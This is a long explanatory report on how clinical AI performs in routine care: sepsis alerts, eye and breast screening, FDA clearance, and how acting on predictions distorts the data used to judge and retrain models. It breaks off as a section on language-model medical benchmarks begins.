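Another sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, did well at new sites. It is a neural network trained on 2014 and 2015 records from Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, which has used it since November 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960 in a test on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments in Ohio.

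An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives the scores at Duke as 0.88 on held-out patients and 0.94 on later ones, so moving the model to another state apparently reduced its performance little or not at all. But the test conditions were favourable. The team used past records instead of a live feed and looked only at the first 36 hours of visits that began in an emergency department, where version 2 of Epic's model also seems to do best.

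Sepsis Watch also produced many false alarms despite a high AUROC. At 60% sensitivity, its PPV was 16% to 24%, about the same as the 13% to 26% for Epic's version 2. However, Valan and colleagues used a stricter test, counting an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours.

The number of alerts depends heavily on the threshold. At the largest of the four departments, a low threshold would have caught almost every case but produced 147 alerts a day, about 47 for each patient who developed sepsis. A higher threshold would have caught 84% of cases with 29 alerts a day, one in five of them correct. Valan and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold after a silent run in which frontline staff check whether the patients the model flags are worth reviewing.

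## How has image-reading AI performed in routine care?

Image-reading models have mostly stayed accurate in routine eye and breast screening, the two areas with the largest studies. Problems have come more often from photographs too poor to read, alarm thresholds that didn't suit the local machines, and doctors' responses to the output.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google's system was over 90% accurate in tests and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

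For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were using a system to grade eye photographs. The system rejected photographs below a set quality to protect its accuracy. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and more than a fifth of their images were rejected. Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39%. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse believed their eyes were healthy.

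The system also needed an internet connection. Uploading each image took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said her clinic had managed only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

A sensitivity calculated only from graded photographs doesn't reflect any of this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sight-threatening disease, and the system detects 95% of cases in the photographs it grades. If it rejects 20% of photographs, and disease is equally common among the rejected patients, it grades 80 of the 100 cases and detects 76. The other 20 are referred to a specialist, along with 180 patients who don't have the disease. If only half of the 20 attend and are diagnosed, the programme finds 86 of the 100 cases, while the system's reported sensitivity is still 95%.

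During the study, the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records, and patients made the trip only if they needed to (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

Beede's fieldwork ran alongside a study of the system's accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) appears to report that study's results, from 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for retina specialists who read the same images. The system was therefore at least as accurate as specialists in the same period that nurses were struggling to use it. Its test score had been a fair guide to its accuracy on usable photographs but had not indicated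 how many photographs would be usable.

### After 600,000 patients in India

Hospitals in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu have used the same system to screen more than 600,000 people. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites, screened between 2019 and 2023. They also list earlier studies, which allows a comparison of results for sight-threatening disease:

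| Patients | Type of test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, first screening | Past images | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Thailand, the same group's second screening | Past images | 90.1% | 97.9% |
| Thailand, 2018–2020 | Live use | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| India, 2019–2023 | Sample from live use | 95.9% | 94.9% |

Sensitivity was no lower in live use than on past images. Specificity was about three percentage points lower, so about 5% of healthy people got a false alarm, up from about 2%. The studies used different patients and different expert graders, so live use may not be the cause of the difference.

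The Indian system flagged every patient with the most advanced disease for referral, including four whose disease it rated as only moderate. However, Brant and colleagues kept only images on which all three expert graders reached a consensus, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

The system still couldn't grade 20.9% of the images, while the experts found only 13.1% ungradable. Among patients over 60, it rejected about a third. Brant and colleagues suggest that cloudy eyes and pupils that don't open fully may explain the higher rate in older people.

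Good results for Google's system don't carry over to its competitors. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several systems in India and found sensitivities from 60% to 98% and specificities from 14% to 96%. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* examined a commercial model trained on hospital photographs, which experts had taken with fixed cameras after using drops to widen the patients' pupils. Field workers in 20 regions of India then used the model with handheld cameras and no drops. It identified 63% of the eyes that needed a referral, and only 30% of the eyes it flagged needed one. The camera, the photographers and the patients had all changed, so the study doesn't show how much of the poor result came from the camera.

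### Mammography software before deep learning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms in 1998, which marked suspicious spots for a radiologist to check. In tests on old mammograms, it had marked many cancers that radiologists had missed. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying extra for its use, and most US clinics adopted it.

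A 2007 study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues covered 222,135 women at 43 US facilities, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection software for reading mammograms. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but chance could explain that increase.

Radiologists using computer-aided detection software still didn't find more cancers in later years, although the software had improved and they may have become more used to it. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 digital mammograms that radiologists had read with the software and 130,000 they had read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way, and sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it.

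The early tests measured whether the software marked a cancer, not whether a radiologist would act on the mark. Suppose the software makes two false marks on each mammogram, and five in every 1,000 women screened have cancer. A radiologist then has to dismiss about 2,000 false marks for every five cancers, and would have found most of those cancers anyway. Radiologists who get used to dismissing false marks can easily dismiss a correct one too.

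### The Swedish trial

Software based on deep learning has a better record. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with high scores, and one radiologist read the rest.

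Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,915 women. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. The table combines these results with the trial's earlier figures on cancers found at screening:

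| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the number of readings by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval was an 18% increase, so the trial narrowly met its criterion. This is good evidence that AI support did not make interval cancers much more common, but it doesn't show that AI made them rarer.

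The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity in the trial was the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78.4%. About two thirds of the increase therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers.

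The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis. Some might never have caused harm, and treating those women would be overtreatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers a real benefit more likely than overtreatment, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but only later screening rounds can show how many of these cancers would have caused harm.

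### The German study

The German study, PRAIM, was larger than MASAI but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use an AI system called Vara. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes Vara.

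Vara tags the least suspicious mammograms as normal. It also has a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judges one of these to be normal, the software shows an alert that prompts the radiologist to look again.

Vara's thresholds carried over well to live use. The company had set them on past German mammograms so that Vara would tag 60% as normal and pick out 1.5% for the safety net. In live use, it tagged 56.7% as normal and picked out 1.5%, even though the sites used machines from five manufacturers.

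The effect on care is less certain, because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the mammograms tagged as normal in Vara and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the suspicious mammograms in the control group. The team adjusted for this by giving the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be in either group, given Vara's tag and the radiologists who read them. The adjustment made a large difference:

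| Per 1,000 women | AI, unadjusted | Control, unadjusted | AI, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back for more tests | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI, with a 95% interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. Before adjustment, it was about 8% higher.

The figures for women called back warrant more caution. The AI group had fewer suspicious mammograms, which should have lowered its unadjusted callback rate, but that rate was higher than the control group's. The radiologists who used the AI most may have called back more women in general. The claim that AI found more cancers without more callbacks therefore depends on how well the analysis accounted for differences between radiologists. A placebo analysis, in which there was no real effect to find, gave a reassuringly small difference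 of 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so it can't rule out a moderate bias.

Ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, accounted for about 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women. Some of these cases would never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have figures for interval cancers, which require two to three years of follow-up.

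### Why did the newer software do better?

The newer models are more accurate, but radiologists also use them differently. PRAIM's safety net showed an alert for only 0.9% of the women in the AI group, and only after a radiologist had judged the mammogram normal. Those 2,233 alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

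Researchers also evaluated the newer systems differently. The early software spread through US clinics on the basis of tests on old images, whereas the MASAI trial compared entire screening procedures, including the radiologists' decisions, and followed the women for two years.

The settings also differed. Sweden and Germany normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, so AI can replace or prompt one of them while another still checks the images. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Specificity was about 91% in Lehman's study, far below the 98.5% in MASAI, so a US clinic can't assume it would get the Swedish results.

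An accurate model helps only if doctors act on its correct warnings. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes two studies of a Google system in Britain's National Health Service. In one, the AI replaced the second of two human readers, and 22 specialists settled disputed cases among 45,602 women. This worked about as well as two human readers and would have needed 46% fewer readings. But the specialists overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had correctly flagged as having cancer. Most of those cancers were hard to see, and doctors had originally found them only between screenings or at the next one.

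England launched a larger trial of AI in breast screening in November 2026 that should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### New machines and new software versions

A threshold that works on one machine may not work on another. In 2023, Clarisse de Vries and colleagues tested a commercial mammography model on past images from one region of the UK. With its preset threshold, the model would have called back 48% of women. A threshold chosen for that region cut this to 13%, compared with the 5% that the screening service actually called back. A software upgrade to the mammography machines then roughly tripled the model's callback rate, although neither the model nor the women's health had changed. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version.

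Google's NHS team found a similar problem when it ran its system silently at 12 London screening sites. The system processed 9,266 cases over about two months at each of two screening services. Xi and Golden report that the live images differed from the older training images, and that the team adjusted the thresholds during the run. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* reports that the system was still more sensitive than the first human reader, with statistically equivalent specificity. The earlier test on 115,973 women had already used a separate threshold for each of its five screening services, so its good results don't show how the system would perform with a single threshold for all of them.

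The AI software can change too. During PRAIM, the company updated Vara ten times and replaced the underlying models three times. The study's results therefore can't be attributed to any one version, though most hospitals would also be using a product that changes over time.

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an update by running two versions of Transpara, the software used in MASAI, on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. Transpara's highest score is 10.

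| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, counting only cancers found at screening | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| AUROC, counting interval cancers too | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| All mammograms with a score of 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found at screening with a score of 10 | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers with a score of 10 | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Radiologists' false alarms with a score of 10 | 25.2% | 31.4% |

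The new version was better overall, but most of the gain was in cancers that radiologists had found without it. It gave its highest score to more of the women whom radiologists had called back unnecessarily, but not to more of the cancers they had missed. This may be because the update brought the software closer to radiologists' judgement, including some of their mistakes.

Many interval cancers also changed score, although the overall figures were nearly equal. The new version raised 23 of the 200 interval cancers to a score of 10 and lowered 24 from 10. A hospital that checked only the overall percentage after the update would have seen almost no difference, although almost a quarter of these cancers had moved into or out of that score.

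The AUROC also depends on which cancers a test includes. For both versions, it was 0.04 to 0.05 higher when Larsen and colleagues counted only the cancers found at screening. A test set that takes its diagnoses from radiologists' findings leaves out the cancers they missed, which are the ones a hospital most wants the software to find.

### How much do radiology models lose at other hospitals?

Most radiology models have never had a trial like MASAI, so the broadest evidence comes from external validation on past images. In 2022, Alice Yu and colleagues reviewed 86 deep-learning models whose developers or other researchers had tested them on outside data:

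| Change on outside data | Models |
|---|---|
| Any fall in performance | 70 of 86 (81%) |
| Fall of at least 0.05 | 42 of 86 (49%) |
| Fall of at least 0.10 | 21 of 86 (24%) |

The drops are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, usually the AUROC. A model whose AUROC drops from 0.90 to 0.80 loses a quarter of its margin over chance, which is 0.50.

The review suggests that a fall in performance is normal but a large one is not inevitable. It can't be used to estimate the odds for a particular product, because these models were mostly research projects, and developers may be less likely to publish a poor external result. The figures also don't separate the causes of the fall. For example, some models may have relied on shortcuts, while others may have been tested on sicker patients or on images from different scanners.

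These falls also don't reflect some of the problems that hospitals meet in live use. Researchers usually remove unreadable images before an external test, so a model like the one in Thailand could do well in the test and still reject a fifth of a clinic's photographs. The AUROC also would not have shown the threshold problem in the UK.

### What lies behind FDA clearance

By January 2026, the FDA had cleared more than 1,200 medical tools that use AI (Handler, 2026, *Clinical AI Has Boomed*). Clearance allows a company to sell a device, but the evidence behind each clearance varies widely.

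Some image-reading devices have passed demanding tests. In 2018, IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, became the first AI system of its kind to receive FDA authorization. Its makers tested it on 900 patients in primary care, its intended setting. *Retinal Physician* reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* gives the FDA's targets as 85% and 82.5%.

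Few other devices had been through such a trial when Eric Wu and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries in 2021. Of 130 AI devices, 126 had only retrospective evidence, from tests on existing data. For 93 of them, the summaries did not report a test at more than one site. Companies may have done more testing than they published, but a hospital could not tell that from the summary.

Recalls give some idea of what goes wrong after devices are authorised. In 2025, Tinglong Dai and colleagues reported in JAMA Health Forum that 60 (6%) of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 had been involved in 182 recalls, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without published clinical testing were more likely to be recalled.

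A recalled device doesn't necessarily leave the market, because the company may only need to correct the software. The absence of a recall also doesn't show that a device is accurate. A company recalls a device after someone notices a fault, and a gradual loss of sensitivity is hard to notice unless a hospital compares the device's output with confirmed diagnoses. Some of the 94% of devices without a recall work well, but perhaps nobody has checked some of the others.

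## How does using a model distort the data by which it is judged?

When a model flags a patient, staff may give a treatment that prevents the predicted event. The record then shows a flagged patient who had no event, the same as if the model had been wrong. A model can therefore score worse in live use than it did on the test set because it is helping patients. A silent run avoids this problem because clinicians never see the predictions.

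Suppose a model flags 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 30% of the flagged patients and 2% of the others would have the event. Doctors treat everyone the model flags, which halves those patients' risk.

| | Doctors ignore the alarms | Doctors act on the alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Events among 1,000 flagged patients | 300 | 150 |
| Events among 9,000 other patients | 180 | 180 |
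| Apparent false alarms | 700 | 850 |
| PPV | 30% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 300/480 = 62.5% | 150/330 = 45% |
| Specificity | 92.6% | 91.2% |
| AUROC of the yes-or-no flag | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The model flagged the same patients in both cases, and acting on its alarms prevented 150 events, but every measure of its accuracy got worse. Its calibration also got worse, because patients with a predicted risk of 30% now have an event rate of 15%. This is concept drift caused by the use of the model itself.

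More effective treatment would make the model look even worse. If it prevented 280 of the 300 events, the flagged patients would have the same 2% event rate as everyone else, and the AUROC would be 0.5. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued that the better a model and its treatments work, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

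If doctors treat flagged patients regardless of how ill they are, the effect on PPV is:

recorded PPV = untreated PPV × (1 − share of flagged patients treated × reduction in risk)

If doctors acted on only half of the alarms in the example, the recorded PPV would be 30% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 22.5%.

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) notes that treatment can't undo a diagnosis in this way, because the patient already had the disease when the model ran. But a diagnostic model can still affect the records. Suppose 190 patients have a disease and the model flags 100 of them. Doctors find every case in the flagged group but only half of the other 90, because they test unflagged patients less. The recorded sensitivity is 100/145, or 69%, although the real figure is 100/190, or 53%.

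### Is the model failing or succeeding?

Suppose that at a second hospital, only 15% of flagged patients would have the event without treatment, and doctors ignore the alarms. Its records would show the same 150 events among flagged patients and 180 among the others. Nobody could tell from the accuracy figures alone whether a hospital has a good model that doctors act on or a worse one that they ignore.

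Vendors can also easily use this to excuse poor results. A rough check is whether the event has become rarer overall. Preventing 150 events among 10,000 patients would lower the hospital's event rate from 4.8% to 3.3%. By this check, prevented events probably explain little of the decline in Kopanitsa's four systems, unless the patients were also becoming sicker.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, suggest that a model's benefits might help explain results such as Michigan's low AUROC for Epic's sepsis model. That is possible, but the same version scored only 0.65 at one site where it ran silently and could not have affected care.

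### Retraining on the changed records

Suppose doctors give extra treatment only to patients with a predicted risk above 20%. Among treated patients with a predicted risk of 30%, only 15% have an event, so the hospital may decide to retrain the model. If the new model doesn't account for the treatment, it will give the same patients a risk of 15%. Doctors then stop treating them, and their event rate returns to 30%. The next retraining raises their predicted risk to 30% again, and the cycle repeats.

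Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove that predictions can swing between two values like this. They can also settle down if doctors respond more gradually. Suppose that the higher the predicted risk, the more care doctors give, so that:

event rate = 30% × (1 − predicted risk / 60%)

| Model | Predicted risk | Event rate after treatment |
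|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 15% |
| Retrained once | 15% | 22.5% |
| Retrained twice | 22.5% | 18.8% |
| Retrained many times | 20% | 20% |

Each 10-point rise in predicted risk lowers the event rate by 5 points, so the gap between the prediction and 20% halves with each retraining. If the same rise lowered the event rate by more than 10 points, the predictions would keep alternating above and below 20% instead of settling there.

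The final model is perfectly calibrated but worse for patients. Doctors give less care at a predicted risk of 20% than at 30%, so 200 of the 1,000 patients have the event, compared with 150 under the original model.

Retraining can also hide a cause of harm. Liley and colleagues give the example of a drug that increases the risk of emergency admission. Doctors see the high predicted risk and stop the drug, which prevents some admissions. A new model trained on the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes will underestimate the drug's danger.

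The proofs assume that each model learns only from the most recent records and that nothing else about the patients or their care changes. Hospitals may therefore not see such regular patterns, but the underlying problem doesn't depend on those assumptions.

### A simulation with 130,000 admissions

Vaid and colleagues simulated the effect of retraining a model, using intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They changed some deaths in the records to survivals, as if staff had acted on a correct warning and saved the patient.

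One experiment divided the Boston data into ten periods and retrained a mortality-prediction model after each, with the alarm threshold set to catch 90% of deaths. When staff prevented only 5% of the deaths the model had correctly predicted, one round of retraining lowered its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and its specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, so the share of survivors who set off a false alarm rose from 56% to 73%.

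ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports this as a loss of up to 39% of the model's specificity, which is a relative fall. The drop is 17 percentage points, and it comes from a period in which even the undisturbed model did worse than usual. Averages over all the periods give a steadier picture. The table also shows a second experiment, in which the team simulated the use of a kidney injury model at Mount Sinai and then trained a new model of death on the altered records:

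| | No events prevented | 5% of correct warnings prevent the event | 50% of correct warnings prevent the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model of death, average specificity | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| New model of death, specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| New model of death, AUPRC | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The kidney model affected the mortality model because preventing kidney injury can prevent deaths that would have followed. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed kidney injury within 72 hours. The simulation changed 18 of these deaths to survivals at the 5% rate and 185 at the 50% rate. The new model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst, so its ranking of patients worsened much less than its specificity.

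The fall in performance is surprisingly large given how few deaths were prevented. One reason may be that a threshold set to catch 90% of deaths depends on the deaths that are hardest to predict, so changing a few records can move it a long way. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect some patients the model had rated low-risk, and it worsened the outcomes of up to 1% of those patients. Prevented deaths may therefore account for only part of the fall.

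In a third experiment, Vaid and colleagues ran both models at once. They assumed that when staff acted on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changed enough to invalidate the other's. When staff acted on 75% of correct predictions, the share of predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. These figures probably overstate the problem, since a patient who has received fluids for their kidneys may still have much the same risk of dying. A hospital can reduce the problem by recalculating every prediction after a change in treatment, but this may require new tests.

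### When a harmful model looks accurate

The opposite can happen when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer because of the side effects. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But these patients would have benefited, because fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

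Suppose there are 1,000 patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing ones:

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | 600 | 600 |
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | 500 | 300 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The AUROC rises because the patients expected to do badly now do even worse. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model was working better, although 200 more patients had died.

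Whether a change in AUROC is good or bad news therefore depends on who received treatment before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the possibilities for a model that divides patients into two groups:

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
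| No one | Only patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The example with 10,000 patients belongs in the last row, where a fall in AUROC meant the treatment was working. The table applies only if the mix of patients stays the same and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer it as a way to look for past harm, not as a substitute for testing a new model properly.

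The paper also proves that, in this two-group setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after launch only if it makes no difference to patients' outcomes, either because doctors treat the same patients as before or because they change treatment only where the change has no effect. A hospital that wants its model to prevent events shouldn't expect the original predictions to stay calibrated.

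Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves an artificial lung machine for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with lung failure a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get the machine and dies. After several years of such decisions, a retrained model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. Even if the machines improve, the hospital's records can't show whether these patients would now benefit.

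Doctors' own predictions may already have affected the records used to train models. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, examined 1,431 people who had been in a coma after cardiac arrest and died, most after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor recovery. A small group drawn from 38 experts reviewed each case. In 64% of cases, at least one expert thought the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment had continued, but all of the experts reviewing the case thought so in only 16%. Nobody can check who was right, but a model trained on these records would treat every death as evidence that such patients can't recover.

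### Recording who received treatment

Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to record when staff act on a prediction. This is a useful start, but developers still have to decide how to use these records. In the simulation, adding them to the model as an input led to overfitting, and the retrained model did worse on new patients. If developers instead removed treated patients from the training data, and doctors had treated all 1,000 flagged patients in the first example, the model would have only the low-risk group to learn from.

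*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This keeps some information about high-risk patients, but the outcomes that remain in the data are still distorted.

A hospital can instead try to estimate what would have happened without treatment. Suppose half of the 1,000 flagged patients have low blood pressure and an untreated risk of 40%, while the other half have a risk of 20%. Doctors treat 80% of the first group and 40% of the second:

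| | Untreated patients | Events among them | Weight per patient | Weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 100 | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Normal blood pressure | 300 | 60 | 1.67 | 100 |

Of the 400 untreated patients, 100 had events. This 25% rate is too low because doctors treated more of the sicker patients. Weighting corrects it by making the 100 untreated patients with low blood pressure represent all 500 patients with low blood pressure, and the other 300 untreated patients represent the 500 without it. This gives 300 events among 1,000 patients, which is the correct rate of 30%.

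This method requires no change to anyone's care, but it works only if every group includes some untreated patients and the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' risk. If doctors also treated people because of signs of illness that nobody recorded, the estimate would still be too low. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) found in simulations that when doctors trust a model too much, a hospital may take longer to detect that the model has got worse.

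Similar problems arise when researchers measure whether alerts help. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a sepsis study in which adjusted mortality was 18.7% lower when staff confirmed an alert within three hours than when they took longer. But staff may respond faster when a ward has more nurses or when an infection is obvious, and both could affect survival. The review rates the study at serious risk of bias.

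Developers can also build models that predict each patient's outcome with and without a treatment. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would show that treatment raises six-month survival by 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and not at all for slow-growing ones. The hospital needed to know this, but learning it reliably requires either a large randomised trial of the treatment or the same assumption that the records are complete.

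### Withholding alerts at random

A hospital can measure untreated risk more directly by hiding some alerts at random. If it hides 100 of the 1,000 alerts in the example, about 30 of those patients will have the event, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 39%. Treatment would have prevented about 15 of those events. Hiding 400 alerts would halve the interval's width but lead to about 60 events that treatment would have prevented.

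In *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022), Liley and colleagues propose a similar method for retraining, in which a "hold-out" group of patients receives no risk scores and the next model is trained on their records. They give two algorithms for choosing the size of this group, and advise developers to plan how they will update a model before they launch it.

Randomly withholding alerts is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether they help. If they turn out to prevent deaths, withholding them becomes much harder to justify, even though the hospital still needs the information this provides. The comparison between patients with and without alerts can also be imperfect, because doctors may learn from the alerts they see and start treating similar patients even when no alert appears.

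### Randomised trials

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best way to test whether a model is safe to use. Some doctors or wards receive the predictions and others don't, and researchers compare the patients' outcomes. Assigning predictions by doctor or ward reduces the problem of doctors applying what they learned from one patient's alert to another patient. The trial also measures whether patients do better, which can't be determined from an accuracy score.

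Such trials are expensive and slow, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a model may be out of date by the time the results appear. In one trial that randomised individual patients, enrolment lasted from March 2019 to August 2024, with a pause during the pandemic, according to Pharmacy Times (2026). The trial tested whether an early visit from a kidney specialist, triggered by an AI warning, would protect patients' kidneys.

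ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial* describes a trial of only 180 patients. Kidney injury developed in 42% of those who had an early specialist visit and 36% of those who had usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff fully followed only 48% of the specialists' recommendations, so the trial can't show whether the warnings would have helped if staff had acted on them more often.

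## Do medical benchmark scores of language models predict how they help patients?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text and answer in words instead of giving a risk score. The best ones now beat human experts on some medical exam questions. Their exam scores have so far been a poor guide to how much they help patients, because in real use someone has to give the model the right information and then act on its answer.

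### Examination questions, written cases and conversations

Researchers mainly use three kinds of test:

| Test | What the model receives | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Examination questions | A short question or finished case description, usually with four possible answers | Share of answers that match the key |
| Written cases | A patient's story, often in stages | Graders compare each answer with a reference |
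| Graded conversations | Messages from a user to a chatbot | Doctors or another AI model check the reply against a list of criteria |

MedQA, the best-known set of exam questions, has 1,273 test questions from the US medical licensing exam, and the pass mark is about 60%. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on it in September 2026. All passed, scoring between 67.5% and 94.7%. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna shared the top score.

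Language models look less capable when they have to work through written cases step by step. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes an April 2026 study that tested 21 models this way on 29 cases. According to Technology Networks, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information, but they did poorly at earlier steps such as listing the possible diagnoses.

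In a benchmark case, a doctor has already picked out the important facts and put them in order, but a real consultation begins before that has been done. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the "preformulation gap". For example, a patient may type only that their head hurts, without mentioning that the pain came on suddenly, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain.

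### The Oxford study

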